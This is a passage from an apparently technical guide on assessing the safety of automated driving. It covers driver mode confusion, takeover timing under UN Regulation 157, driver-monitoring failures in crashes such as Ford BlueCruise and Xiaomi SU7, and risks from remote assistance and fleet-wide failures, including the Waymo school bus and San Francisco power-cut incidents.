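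- The driver hears the chime and takes over, then the markings reappear and the steering silently resumes. The driver now believes the car is not steering when it is, and may struggle against the wheel.

The chime would probably make confusion rarer, but it raises the number of different mismatches from one to two. A better fix is to use one tone when steering starts and another when it is unavailable, including when the driver has just pressed the button. The two columns then always match, provided the driver hears the tones and knows what they mean.

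Rushby had a similar experience with a small model of the MD-88 autopilot. The program found the original problem in 0.24 seconds. When Rushby entered the repair that Leveson and Palmer had suggested, the program found that the repair created a new surprise, and Rushby had to make two more changes to remove all the mismatches. Rushby did not claim that the model accurately represented the real autopilot.

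Rushby also modelled a pilot who sometimes misremembers the mode but looks at an indicator light before every action, and found that the light prevented surprises. A light would not be enough for the car in the example, because a driver who wrongly believes the car is steering is in danger from taking no action, and so has no particular reason to look at the light. The car needs a signal for the loss of steering that reaches a driver who is looking elsewhere, as well as a display that stays on.

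*Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) applies model checking to ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control. It identifies 23 mode changes for which two systems built to the standard could behave differently, and traces them to three ambiguities. Another check found 52 changes that might leave the driver unsure of the system's state. Byrnes and Sturton note that some of this ambiguity is desirable, because a car that announced every internal change would overwhelm its driver. Someone therefore still has to decide which mismatches are dangerous.

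### What drivers believed on the road

Model checking can show that a signal exists, but not whether people notice it. In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people each drive a modified Volvo for about 45 minutes on a public highway near Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and a simulated Level 3, in which a person hidden in the back seat drove. Every participant used two dashboard displays, an older design and a redesign meant to make the driver's responsibilities clearer.

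| What the researchers observed | Times with older display | Times with redesign | Drivers involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched Level 2 off by accident | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 where it was unavailable | 16 | 3 | 4 or 15 (the paper gives both) |
| Took hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 0 | 3 | 3 |

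The redesign did not clearly help. Attempts to start Level 3 in the wrong place fell sharply, but Kim and colleagues suspect the cause was trial and error rather than the display. Hands-off driving at Level 2, the more dangerous mistake, became more common. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) analysed the same drives and concluded that drivers' preconceptions were a major cause of the errors. This is plausible, but with 16 people the study could easily have missed a real benefit from either display. For instance, 3 confused drivers out of 16 is 19%, but the true share among similar drivers could be from about 4% to 46%.

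Some of these errors are not mode confusion in the narrow sense. In two of the 11 hands-off cases, the drivers kept their hands near the wheel, apparently to test what the system would do.

The confusion after a takeover request is clearer. Two of the three drivers expected the car to return to Level 2, but it returned to manual driving. In the motorway example, such a driver might take the wheel at the cones, steer into the next lane and expect the car to keep its distance from the lorry ahead.

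Earlier road studies found similar mistakes. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) summarises one by Wilson and colleagues, in which people driving a Tesla Model S thought it was at Level 2 when it was controlling only the speed, or nothing at all. They often learned of their mistake from the car's unexpected behaviour or from the researchers rather than from the display. Some missed an accidental deactivation that came with a sound, which is a reason not to rely on the tones in the worked example. Feldhütter and colleagues found that drivers made more mode errors when the car alternated between Levels 2 and 3 than when it offered only Level 2.

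Van der Ploeg and colleagues found a different problem when they tested a BMW 740d in Germany for the Dutch authorities. The traffic ahead sped up, and the Level 3 system asked the driver to take over. The driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, but nothing happened because the driver was touching the wheel too lightly for the car to detect a grip. Under the UN rules, the accelerator can end Level 3 driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The rule is a sensible protection against accidental takeovers, but the team suggests a spoken or audible prompt to grip the wheel.

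### How an assessor looks for mode confusion

The assessor starts with a mode inventory, which lists who steers, who controls the speed and who watches the road in each mode. It also lists every way into and out of the mode and what the driver sees, hears or feels when the mode changes. The owner's manual is a reasonable starting point, but the assessor needs to check it in the car. Van der Ploeg and colleagues expected from the BMW's manual that the hands-off mode would start by itself, but it started only when the driver let go of the wheel. The manual also didn't make clear which mode followed Level 3.

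The inventory should include the conditions for each mode. BMW's Level 3 system has more than 30 conditions, including a dry road, enough washer fluid and a driver without gloves. A driver cannot keep track of them all, and many mode changes will seem to happen for no reason.

Once the inventory is complete, the assessor can turn it into a state model and search the model as in the worked example. The search should flag mode changes that aren't signaled to the driver, inputs whose effect depends on the mode, and pairs of modes that look alike to the driver. The assessor then tests each flagged situation in trials with real drivers.

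In a simulator trial, the assessor can pause the drive at unpredictable moments, blank the displays and ask questions. "Who is steering?" and "What will happen if you let go of the wheel?" are better than "Which mode are you in?", since a driver may know a mode's name without knowing what it does. The questions make people pay more attention to the mode, so each participant should get only a few. Behaviour is a useful second measure but a poor substitute for the questions, because a slow reaction can also come from tiredness or distraction. Small trials can also miss mode confusion. If none of 16 drivers makes a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 17%, and it takes about 300 drivers without a mistake to bring that figure down to 1%.

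Road data can reveal confusion that the trials missed. NHTSA analysed 956 reported crashes in its investigation of Autopilot and found 467 that were relevant and had enough data. In 111 of these, almost a quarter, the car left the road after the driver's inputs had inadvertently switched off the steering function. This figure does not show how often accidental deactivation happens, because it excludes drivers who noticed in time. A manufacturer can look for those drivers in its fleet's logs, for example by searching for cases where the steering function switched off and nobody held the wheel for the next two seconds, or where the driver immediately switched it back on.

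### The limits of vehicle logs

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a person inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the car's data showed that the driver then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car went straight on at a junction where it had to turn right, and hit the house at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

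This preliminary finding establishes that the driver pressed the accelerator, but not why. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police they had passed out while using Autopilot, and that the driver's phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* quotes Tesla's head of AI, who wrote that the accelerator was still down after the crash.

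At least four explanations fit the pedal data. The driver may have lost consciousness with a foot on the accelerator, or mistaken the accelerator for the brake. They may have wanted to go faster and expected the car to keep steering and make the turn, which would be mode confusion. Or they may have accelerated deliberately without expecting any help from the car. The phone searches suggest impatience with the system, but they don't show what the driver expected it to do at the junction. In July the NTSB was still investigating the probable cause, and the present evidence doesn't establish that the crash was a case of mode confusion.

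Footage of the driver, medical records and the exact movement of both pedals could rule out some of these explanations. But even a complete log would contain only the car's state and the driver's inputs, so investigators would still have to infer what the driver believed.

An assessor can still test whether drivers could be confused without knowing what happened in Katy. Drivers in a simulator could press the accelerator shortly before a junction, with the system on, and then say whether they expect the car to steer and brake for the junction. In the 2024 survey by Kim and colleagues, 55.6% of respondents expected a Level 2 car to continue steering after the driver pressed the accelerator. If drivers of a particular car wrongly expect this, the car needs a clearer signal when the driver overrides the system.

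## Assessing the handover of control to a driver

A driver who knows which mode the car is in can still fail to take control in time. The difficulty depends on how control returns to the driver.

In a planned handover, the system predicts well in advance that it will have to stop driving, for example because a motorway exit is coming up, so it can request the takeover early. An urgent takeover request follows something the system did not predict, such as cones that are not on its map. In a silent disengagement, the system stops steering or controlling the speed without a signal that the driver notices, which can cause mode confusion, where the driver thinks the system is still in control. The system may also fail to detect a problem, such as a stopped lorry ahead, and carry on as normal, so the driver has to notice it unaided.

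A Level 2 driver has to cope with all of these situations, but a Level 3 driver should almost never have to notice a hazard unaided. An assessor should test each situation separately, since people who manage a planned handover comfortably may do badly in an urgent one.

### What the driver has to do

Suppose the user of the motorway system is reading a message when the takeover request sounds. To get past the cones safely, they have to:

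1. notice the request;
2. look at the road and the mirrors;
3. understand that the cones close their own lane;
4. choose between braking and merging;
5. act, by steering or braking;
6. stabilise the car, so that it travels at a suitable speed in a lane that is open.

Hands on the wheel show only that the driver is ready to steer. A driver may grab the wheel by reflex before looking up, and a grip sensor would register this as a response even if the driver had no idea that the lane was closed. The driver may also steer too sharply and need several seconds to steady the car. Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first intervention, so the time can be short even if the driver swerves into a lorry.

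### How far ten seconds goes

At 100 km/h, the car covers 27.8 metres a second, so a ten-second warning has to start 278 metres before the cones. If the camera first recognises the cones at 150 metres, the driver has at most 5.4 seconds, however good the alarm is. At 130 km/h, the driver has at most 4.2 seconds.

The system can lengthen this time by slowing down or by receiving information about the closure earlier. The table assumes that the car starts at 100 km/h and that the brakes respond immediately.

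| What the system does | Time until the car stops or reaches the cones | Result if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a takeover at 150 m and holds its speed | 5.4 s | Hits the cones at 100 km/h |
| Requests a takeover at 150 m and slows to 60 km/h at 2 m/s² | 7.1 s | Hits the cones at 60 km/h |
| Requests a takeover at 150 m and brakes at 2.6 m/s² until it stops | 10.7 s | Stops just before the cones |
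| Requests a takeover at 1,000 m after a map warning and holds its speed | 36 s | Hits the cones at 100 km/h |

The map warning gives the driver by far the most time, but it works only for mapped closures and doesn't help a driver who has fallen asleep. The automatic stop protects that driver and the road workers, but it leaves a stationary car in a live lane. A sensible design uses the map warning where it can and keeps the automatic stop available in every case.

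The system has to start braking early. If it holds its speed for three seconds while waiting for the driver to respond, only 67 metres remain. The car then has to brake at 5.8 m/s², which is hard enough to surprise the driver behind.

### The rule in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Systems may drive at up to 130 km/h, but only those that can change lanes while coming to an emergency stop may exceed 60 km/h. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand".

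For a planned event, the demand that the driver take over must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks the system did not know about, the demand must come as soon as the system detects the event. Within four seconds of the demand starting, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as vibration. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It must wait at least ten seconds after the start of the demand to do so, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights, aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach. The system then switches off, and the driver has to restart the car before using the system again.

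The ten seconds are the minimum time the system must keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond, not a guaranteed warning time. At 100 km/h, driving for ten seconds and then braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes about 375 metres, and at 130 km/h about 525 metres. For a planned event, an assessor can compare these distances with how far before the event the system issues its demand.

If the car first recognised cones at 150 metres, it would pass them long before the ten seconds ran out. Under a separate requirement, the system must be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. The car therefore has to brake while it is still asking the driver to take over, as in the third row of the table.

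The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, must each have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. In the slowest sequence this allows, 55 seconds (30 + 15 + 10) pass between the last sign of an available driver and the earliest start of the stopping manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car travels almost 2 kilometres in that time. This is acceptable if the system can handle everything on those 2 kilometres by itself, and an assessor should ask for evidence that it can.

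During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road ahead or the mirrors. This check is much better than a grip sensor alone, but a driver can look straight at a hazard without realising that they need to act.

### Drivers who looked and still crashed

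In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) showed on a test track that drivers supervising automation can crash into an object they are looking at. In three experiments, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable system that steered and controlled the speed. After 30 minutes, the car in front pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag that the system did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

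With 76 people, the true share could be from about 19% to 39%, and even the lower figure is alarming. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers had not understood that they needed to act. They had just watched the car drive well for half an hour, so it was reasonable, though wrong, to expect it to deal with the object too.

The experiment's result counts most strongly against Level 2 designs that rely on eyes on the road as proof that the driver is ready. It does not show how often a Level 3 driver would miss a takeover request, because the drivers in the experiment received none. A driver who hears a loud request at least learns that the car will not handle the problem alone.

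### Why the average is the wrong design figure

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, provides the broadest evidence on takeover times. In these studies, average times were shorter when the situation was urgent, when drivers had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request used sound or vibration rather than only a light. Average times were longer when drivers held a phone or other device or did a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

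These averages are hard to use for design because takeover times depend on urgency. Drivers respond faster when they can tell that they have to, and more slowly when the first alert allows more time. A trial with a five-second deadline may therefore produce an average of two seconds, but two seconds are not necessarily enough, because some of those drivers will have rushed the steps of looking and understanding.

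Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers can need much longer to take control than the averages in the meta-analysis, and that collisions occur among these outliers. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so an average may leave out the worst result in the experiment.

An invented example shows how much the slow drivers matter. Takeover times often have a long tail to the right, which a lognormal distribution describes reasonably well. The share of drivers who need longer than *t* seconds is then

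$$P(T>t) = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\ln m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where *m* is the median time, σ is the spread and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a median of 2.5 seconds and a spread of 0.6, the average is 3 seconds, which sounds comfortable for a driver who has 5.4. But about 10% of drivers need longer than 5.4 seconds, and 1% need longer than ten. In a fleet that meets 10,000 lane closures a day, 1,000 drivers a day would be too late with the shorter warning and about 100 with the longer one.

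Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a longer average takeover time have a wider spread. If holding a phone raises the average in the example from 3 to 4 seconds and the spread grows in proportion, the share of drivers who fail to take over within ten seconds more than triples, from 1.0% to 3.4%.

A manufacturer should base its warning time on how long slow drivers take to resume control, measured under the worst conditions in which it allows the system to be used. It should also state what the car does when a driver takes even longer or cannot respond at all, for example after losing consciousness.

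### The Xiaomi crash in Tongling

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Tongling, eastern China, killing all three people in it. The car was using Xiaomi's driver assistance system, Navigate on Autopilot, at 116 km/h. Zhu reports in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* that roadworks had redirected the traffic. The scene therefore resembled the running example.

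The published timings come from Xiaomi, which gave its data to the police. According to Fortune (2025), the driver had switched on the system less than 20 minutes before the crash, and the car had issued alerts because the driver did not seem to be holding the wheel. The system then warned of an obstacle. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports that the driver took over within a second and that the car crashed about three seconds later, still travelling at 97 km/h.

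The driver took over in under a second, which would look excellent in a table of results, but the car lost only 19 km/h in the next three seconds, an average deceleration of about 1.8 m/s². It covered roughly 89 metres in that time, while full braking at 8 m/s² could have stopped it in about 65. This suggests the driver was still working out what was happening. The conclusion is uncertain because the timings are coarse. If the driver had two seconds rather than three, the car covered only 59 metres, and even full braking could not have stopped it in that distance.

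Shen reports in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* that the Tongling authorities set up a special investigation team. An investigator would want brake and steering data recorded at least every tenth of a second, and the time the car's sensors first detected the barrier. By July 2025, Chinese regulators were finalising stricter rules for driver assistance, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

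### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

In two US crashes in early 2024, drivers using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, never took over. The NTSB's final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles*, dates from 31 March 2026.

In San Antonio on 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph. The Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds, but the Ford's driver was looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. The Ford had sounded alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the impact because the driver was looking away. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

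The car's monitoring system classified this driver as attentive. It gave an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. The driver could therefore have looked at the screen for most of a journey without another alert.

In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit, killing their drivers. The Mach-E's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. The monitoring system recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash, but its camera had also photographed the driver holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators put another person in the same position with a phone, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the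 road.

Neither car braked. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because of the risk of false alarms, and the owner's manual did not state this limit. The separate emergency braking did not activate either. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary car ahead only 0.4 seconds before impact. The drivers got no takeover request because nothing had triggered one. Avoiding the crashes therefore depended on the drivers, and the monitoring system had wrongly classified them as watching the road.

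The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who relied too much on the automation and failed to respond, with alcohol as a further cause in Philadelphia. It also criticised Ford's design, including for allowing hands-free driving at up to 80 mph in roadworks with a lower speed limit. Among other changes, it wants Ford's driver monitoring to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period and to distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road. It also wants emergency braking to stay switched on whenever BlueCruise is running.

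Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, already expects stricter monitoring. It expects an alert after a driver looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the total. In San Antonio, the three-second limit would have triggered the last alert at least two seconds, or 67 metres, earlier. None of the driver's final glances at the road lasted long enough to reset the total. The driver might still not have responded to an earlier alert, since two alerts had already failed to hold their attention.

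These investigations don't show how often BlueCruise drivers crash in this way. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) gives the distance travelled, but the number of crashes is less certain. Ford, for example, learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum.

### Testing a handover

A driving simulator is the best place to start, because the team can stage a collision course with a lorry and repeat it exactly. However, participants know they cannot get hurt. Simple simulator experiments in which they have nothing else to do also tend to produce shorter takeover times, which can make a system look better than it is. The team can check whether the simulator results hold by using a real car and a soft dummy vehicle on a test track. Supervised trials on public roads, with a safety driver who has a second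 set of pedals, are suitable for planned handovers and for observing what people do during an hour of automated driving, but staging an emergency there would be unethical.

Participants should not work for the manufacturer, and some should be new to such systems. Age has no consistent effect on takeover time, so balancing the sample by age does not make up for testing only alert drivers who are not using a phone. Some participants should use a phone, if the system allows it, and some should drive late in the evening after a long, uneventful automated stretch. The NTSB cites a 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues in which newer Level 2 systems, which steered for longer without interruption, led drivers to engage in considerably more non-driving activities. Improving the automation can therefore make the handover worse, so the team should repeat the trials after a major update.

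Only a participant's response to the first surprise helps predict what happens on the road, so each person supplies one result. Later responses show how people react when they expect trouble, which is useful for studying training. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of phone users, sleepy drivers and beginners would fail, the team would need to test about 300 people from each group, or 900 in all, without a failure. Few projects will test that many, so the safety argument usually has to rest on the automatic stop rather than on the drivers.

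The team should record every step from the driver's first look at the road until the car is stable again, and keep recording for perhaps half a minute after the takeover. Useful measures of quality include the smallest gap to other vehicles, the hardest braking, drift within the lane and whether the driver checked the mirror before merging. The team could take a pass mark from UN Regulation 157, under which a system changing lanes generally must not force an approaching vehicle to brake harder than 3 m/s², and apply the same limit to a driver who has just taken over.

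Driver monitoring needs its own tests. The team can copy the NTSB's phone test and add patterns of short glances, sunglasses and drivers who stare ahead without responding to questions. Sleepiness deserves particular attention because the monitoring camera in the two Fords was not designed to detect it, and Ford's separate drowsiness feature worked only while the driver was steering, so it didn't help in hands-free mode.

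### Is Level 3 worth having?

The argument for Level 3 starts from the fact that Level 2 relies on people to watch a machine that nearly always works. People are bad at this, and both BlueCruise drivers failed to do it. Under the UN rules, a Level 3 system has to stop for a stationary vehicle by itself, and the driver gets a clear request to take over rather than having to notice the hazard. Ford is moving in this direction too, with its first eyes-off system due in 2028, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026).

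One objection to Level 3 is that it replaces supervising the car, which people do badly, with taking over on request, which they may do no better. A driver who has been watching a film for an hour knows less about the traffic than one who has been glancing at a screen, and urgent requests to take over will be so rare that each one comes as a surprise. A car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3 also increases the risk of mode confusion.

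Victor and colleagues recommend that automation should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must take an active part. This recommendation can be used to argue for going straight from driver assistance to Level 4, because Level 3 seems to meet neither condition. Drivers are told they may stop paying attention but are then asked to help.

But a Level 3 system that can always stop safely does not rely on the driver for safety. Its takeover request lets the driver avoid an unwanted stop, and a late response only delays the occupants. The dispute is therefore about how safe the automatic stop is. UN Regulation 157 allows the car to stop in its own lane when the system cannot reach anywhere better, and roadworks often remove the hard shoulder where a motorway system is most likely to need it. With the invented figures above, about 100 drivers a day would miss even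 a ten-second warning. If their cars can leave the traffic lane or stop where following drivers have a long clear view, Level 3 is defensible and probably safer than hands-free Level 2. If the cars would often stop just after a bend, the manufacturer should restrict the system to roads where they can stop more safely, or wait until it can offer Level 4.

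## Assessing remote assistance and failures shared by a whole fleet

A Level 4 car can stop when its software cannot decide what to do, but a stopped car may block the road. Operators therefore also let the car contact a person elsewhere. That person may be wrong, slow or unreachable, and if one help desk serves a thousand cars, all of them can be without help at once.

### Advice and remote driving

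In remote assistance, a person in another location gives the car information or advice while the car's software keeps steering and braking. In remote driving, that person steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a mobile network.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) replied that remote staff at Aurora, a driverless lorry company, can advise but cannot drive. Waymo wrote in a letter in the same collection that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. The agents answer questions that the cars send, usually within seconds, and then return to a common pool. They do not watch the cars continuously.

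Delay is more dangerous in remote driving than in remote assistance. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a remotely driven car at 10 mph would travel more than 2 metres between filming an obstacle and receiving the command to brake, even if the operator reacted instantly.

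The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) criticises Waymo for the longer delay when agents work from abroad, but acknowledges that no research has established what delay makes advice dangerous. A delay of a tenth of a second is small compared with the several seconds an agent needs to look and answer. An assessor should instead measure how old the agent's picture is by the time the car acts on the answer.

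Remote advice can also have nearly the same effect as remote driving. Waymo's agents may suggest a path around an obstacle, and the car follows it unless it detects a reason not to. If the car's sensors miss a low chain across that path, the agent has in effect steered the car into the chain.

### One request from start to finish

A driverless taxi might stop at a row of cones where a worker is directing traffic. It then sends a question, which the operator's software assigns to an agent with the right training. The agent looks at the camera views and, at the robotaxi company Zoox, also sees the car's plan. The agent may answer yes or no, approve the car's plan, or give it a different path. The car then checks the answer against its own sensor data and either acts on it or rejects it.

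| Step | How it can fail at the cones |
|---|---|
| Question | The car asks whether the lane is closed, when it needs to know whether the worker is waving it through |
| Video | A lorry hides the worker, or the picture freezes |
| Delay | The worker changes the signal before the answer arrives |
| Answer | The agent mistakes "stop" for "go" |
| Use of the answer | The car obeys a wrong answer, or rejects a correct one and blocks the road |

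A driver who reaches the cones has been watching the road for some time. But the remote agent first sees the scene when the question arrives, and may not know that the worker stopped three other cars a moment earlier.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. According to the NTSB, an empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The robotaxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

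Five human drivers also passed the bus, but the automated car made the mistake in a new way. Its software had correctly stopped the car, and then a person in another state gave the answer that set it moving again.

The prompt's wording may have contributed to the agent's error because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking "Is this a school bus?" and "Are its red lights flashing or its stop arms out?" separately would show which point the agent got wrong. A "cannot tell" button would let an unsure agent avoid guessing. The NTSB has not published which answers the agent could choose from.

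Another possible cause is that the agent couldn't see the bus's signals clearly. The first three cars passed between the bus and the robotaxi, so one of them could have hidden a stop arm while the agent was looking. The bus's lights flash, so a frozen picture might show them off. Unless the agent's picture dated from before the stop arms came out, delay seems a less likely cause, because the arms were still out when the robotaxi moved.

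The companies told Markey that their cars reject dangerous advice, but his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The doubt is justified, and it applies to every operator. A car can reject a path when its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer when it requested help because it could not resolve the question itself.

An invented example shows how much weight an answer deserves. Suppose the software puts the probability of active signals at 90%, and agents answer this question correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

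$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

A 16% chance of driving past children boarding a bus is far too high, even though the agent is very reliable. A second "No" from another agent would reduce the chance to about 0.4%, but only if the two agents' errors were independent. They would not be independent if both agents saw the same blocked view.

The NTSB is still investigating all aspects of the incident and has not determined the probable cause. It has not yet explained what the agent saw, why the agent answered "No" or how the software weighed that answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo had recalled its software a month before the incident because of how it behaved around school buses. The agent who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan, so a rule requiring all agents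 to work in the United States would not have prevented the error.

### Collisions under remote driving

Tesla allows its remote staff to drive. In its letter to Markey, Tesla calls this a last resort for moving a stuck car. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less and cannot exceed 10 mph.

By July 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA three collisions that happened while a remote operator was driving the vehicle. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes all three, and Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) and *Report 13781-15395* (2026) reproduce two of the filings.

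| Date and place | What the remote operator hit | Speed | Operator type in the filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph | Blank or a person in the car |
| January 2026, Austin | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph | "None" |
| May 2026, Houston | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | "Remote (Commercial / Test)" |

None of the cars carried passengers, but the July 2025 collision left the safety monitor in the car with minor injuries, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*. The total may now be higher, as *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) mentions five interventions by remote operators in NHTSA's latest crash reports.

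A search of the filings by operator type would have found only the Houston crash. The other two became identifiable in 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its written accounts, so an assessor needs to read those accounts as well as the coded fields.

Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, which is inevitable because crash reports omit successful interventions. Tesla does not publish how often its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a collision rate for remote driving.

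The filings show that a speed limit reduces the damage but does not prevent the collision. Delay is a poor explanation for the Houston crash, because a car at 2 mph moves only 27 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. The main problem was probably the operator's view of the ground. An assessor should ask what the operator can see close to the bumpers and whether automatic braking stays on while a person is driving remotely.

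Waymo has a more limited tool, which moves a stopped car out of a fast lane at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. In February 2026, the company said it had never used this tool outside training.

### Why failures coincide

If each of 1,000 cars is independently stuck for one hour in every thousand, one car is stuck on average, and almost never more than five at once. A fleet that runs without failures for 999 hours and then has every car stop for an hour has the same average. One recovery crew could handle the independent failures, but no city has enough tow trucks to recover 1,000 cars at once.

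The cars in a fleet share maps, mobile networks and a remote help desk as well as software. One wrong map entry can send every car into the same closed street, and a failed mobile network cuts off all the cars in a district. The help desk links the cars in a less obvious way, because a car that needs only simple help may have to wait behind hundreds of others.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent before going, a precaution that dated from the company's early deployment.

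According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

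*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. The agency identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

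Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. The city's figure is probably too low, because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records. SFMTA also concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

Most of the city's reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Cars already on the streets still have to park or return to a depot after a service stops accepting new passengers.

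In its letter to Markey, Waymo stresses that a car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for an answer. In its account of the power cut, the company explains that its cars wait at a dark junction until an agent responds. A waiting car can still avoid a collision, but it blocks the junction. An assessor should therefore ask, for every type of question a car sends, what the car does if nobody ever answers.

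The hotline was not a reliable backup. Waymo told a hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed its answers to emergency workers, according to SFCTA, the county transport authority. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS notes that agents may need to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in its cars' requests for help with dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need to ask less often. This is a better remedy than hiring hundreds of agents, but if someone marks the wrong area, every car there receives the same false information.

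### The stoppage in Wuhan

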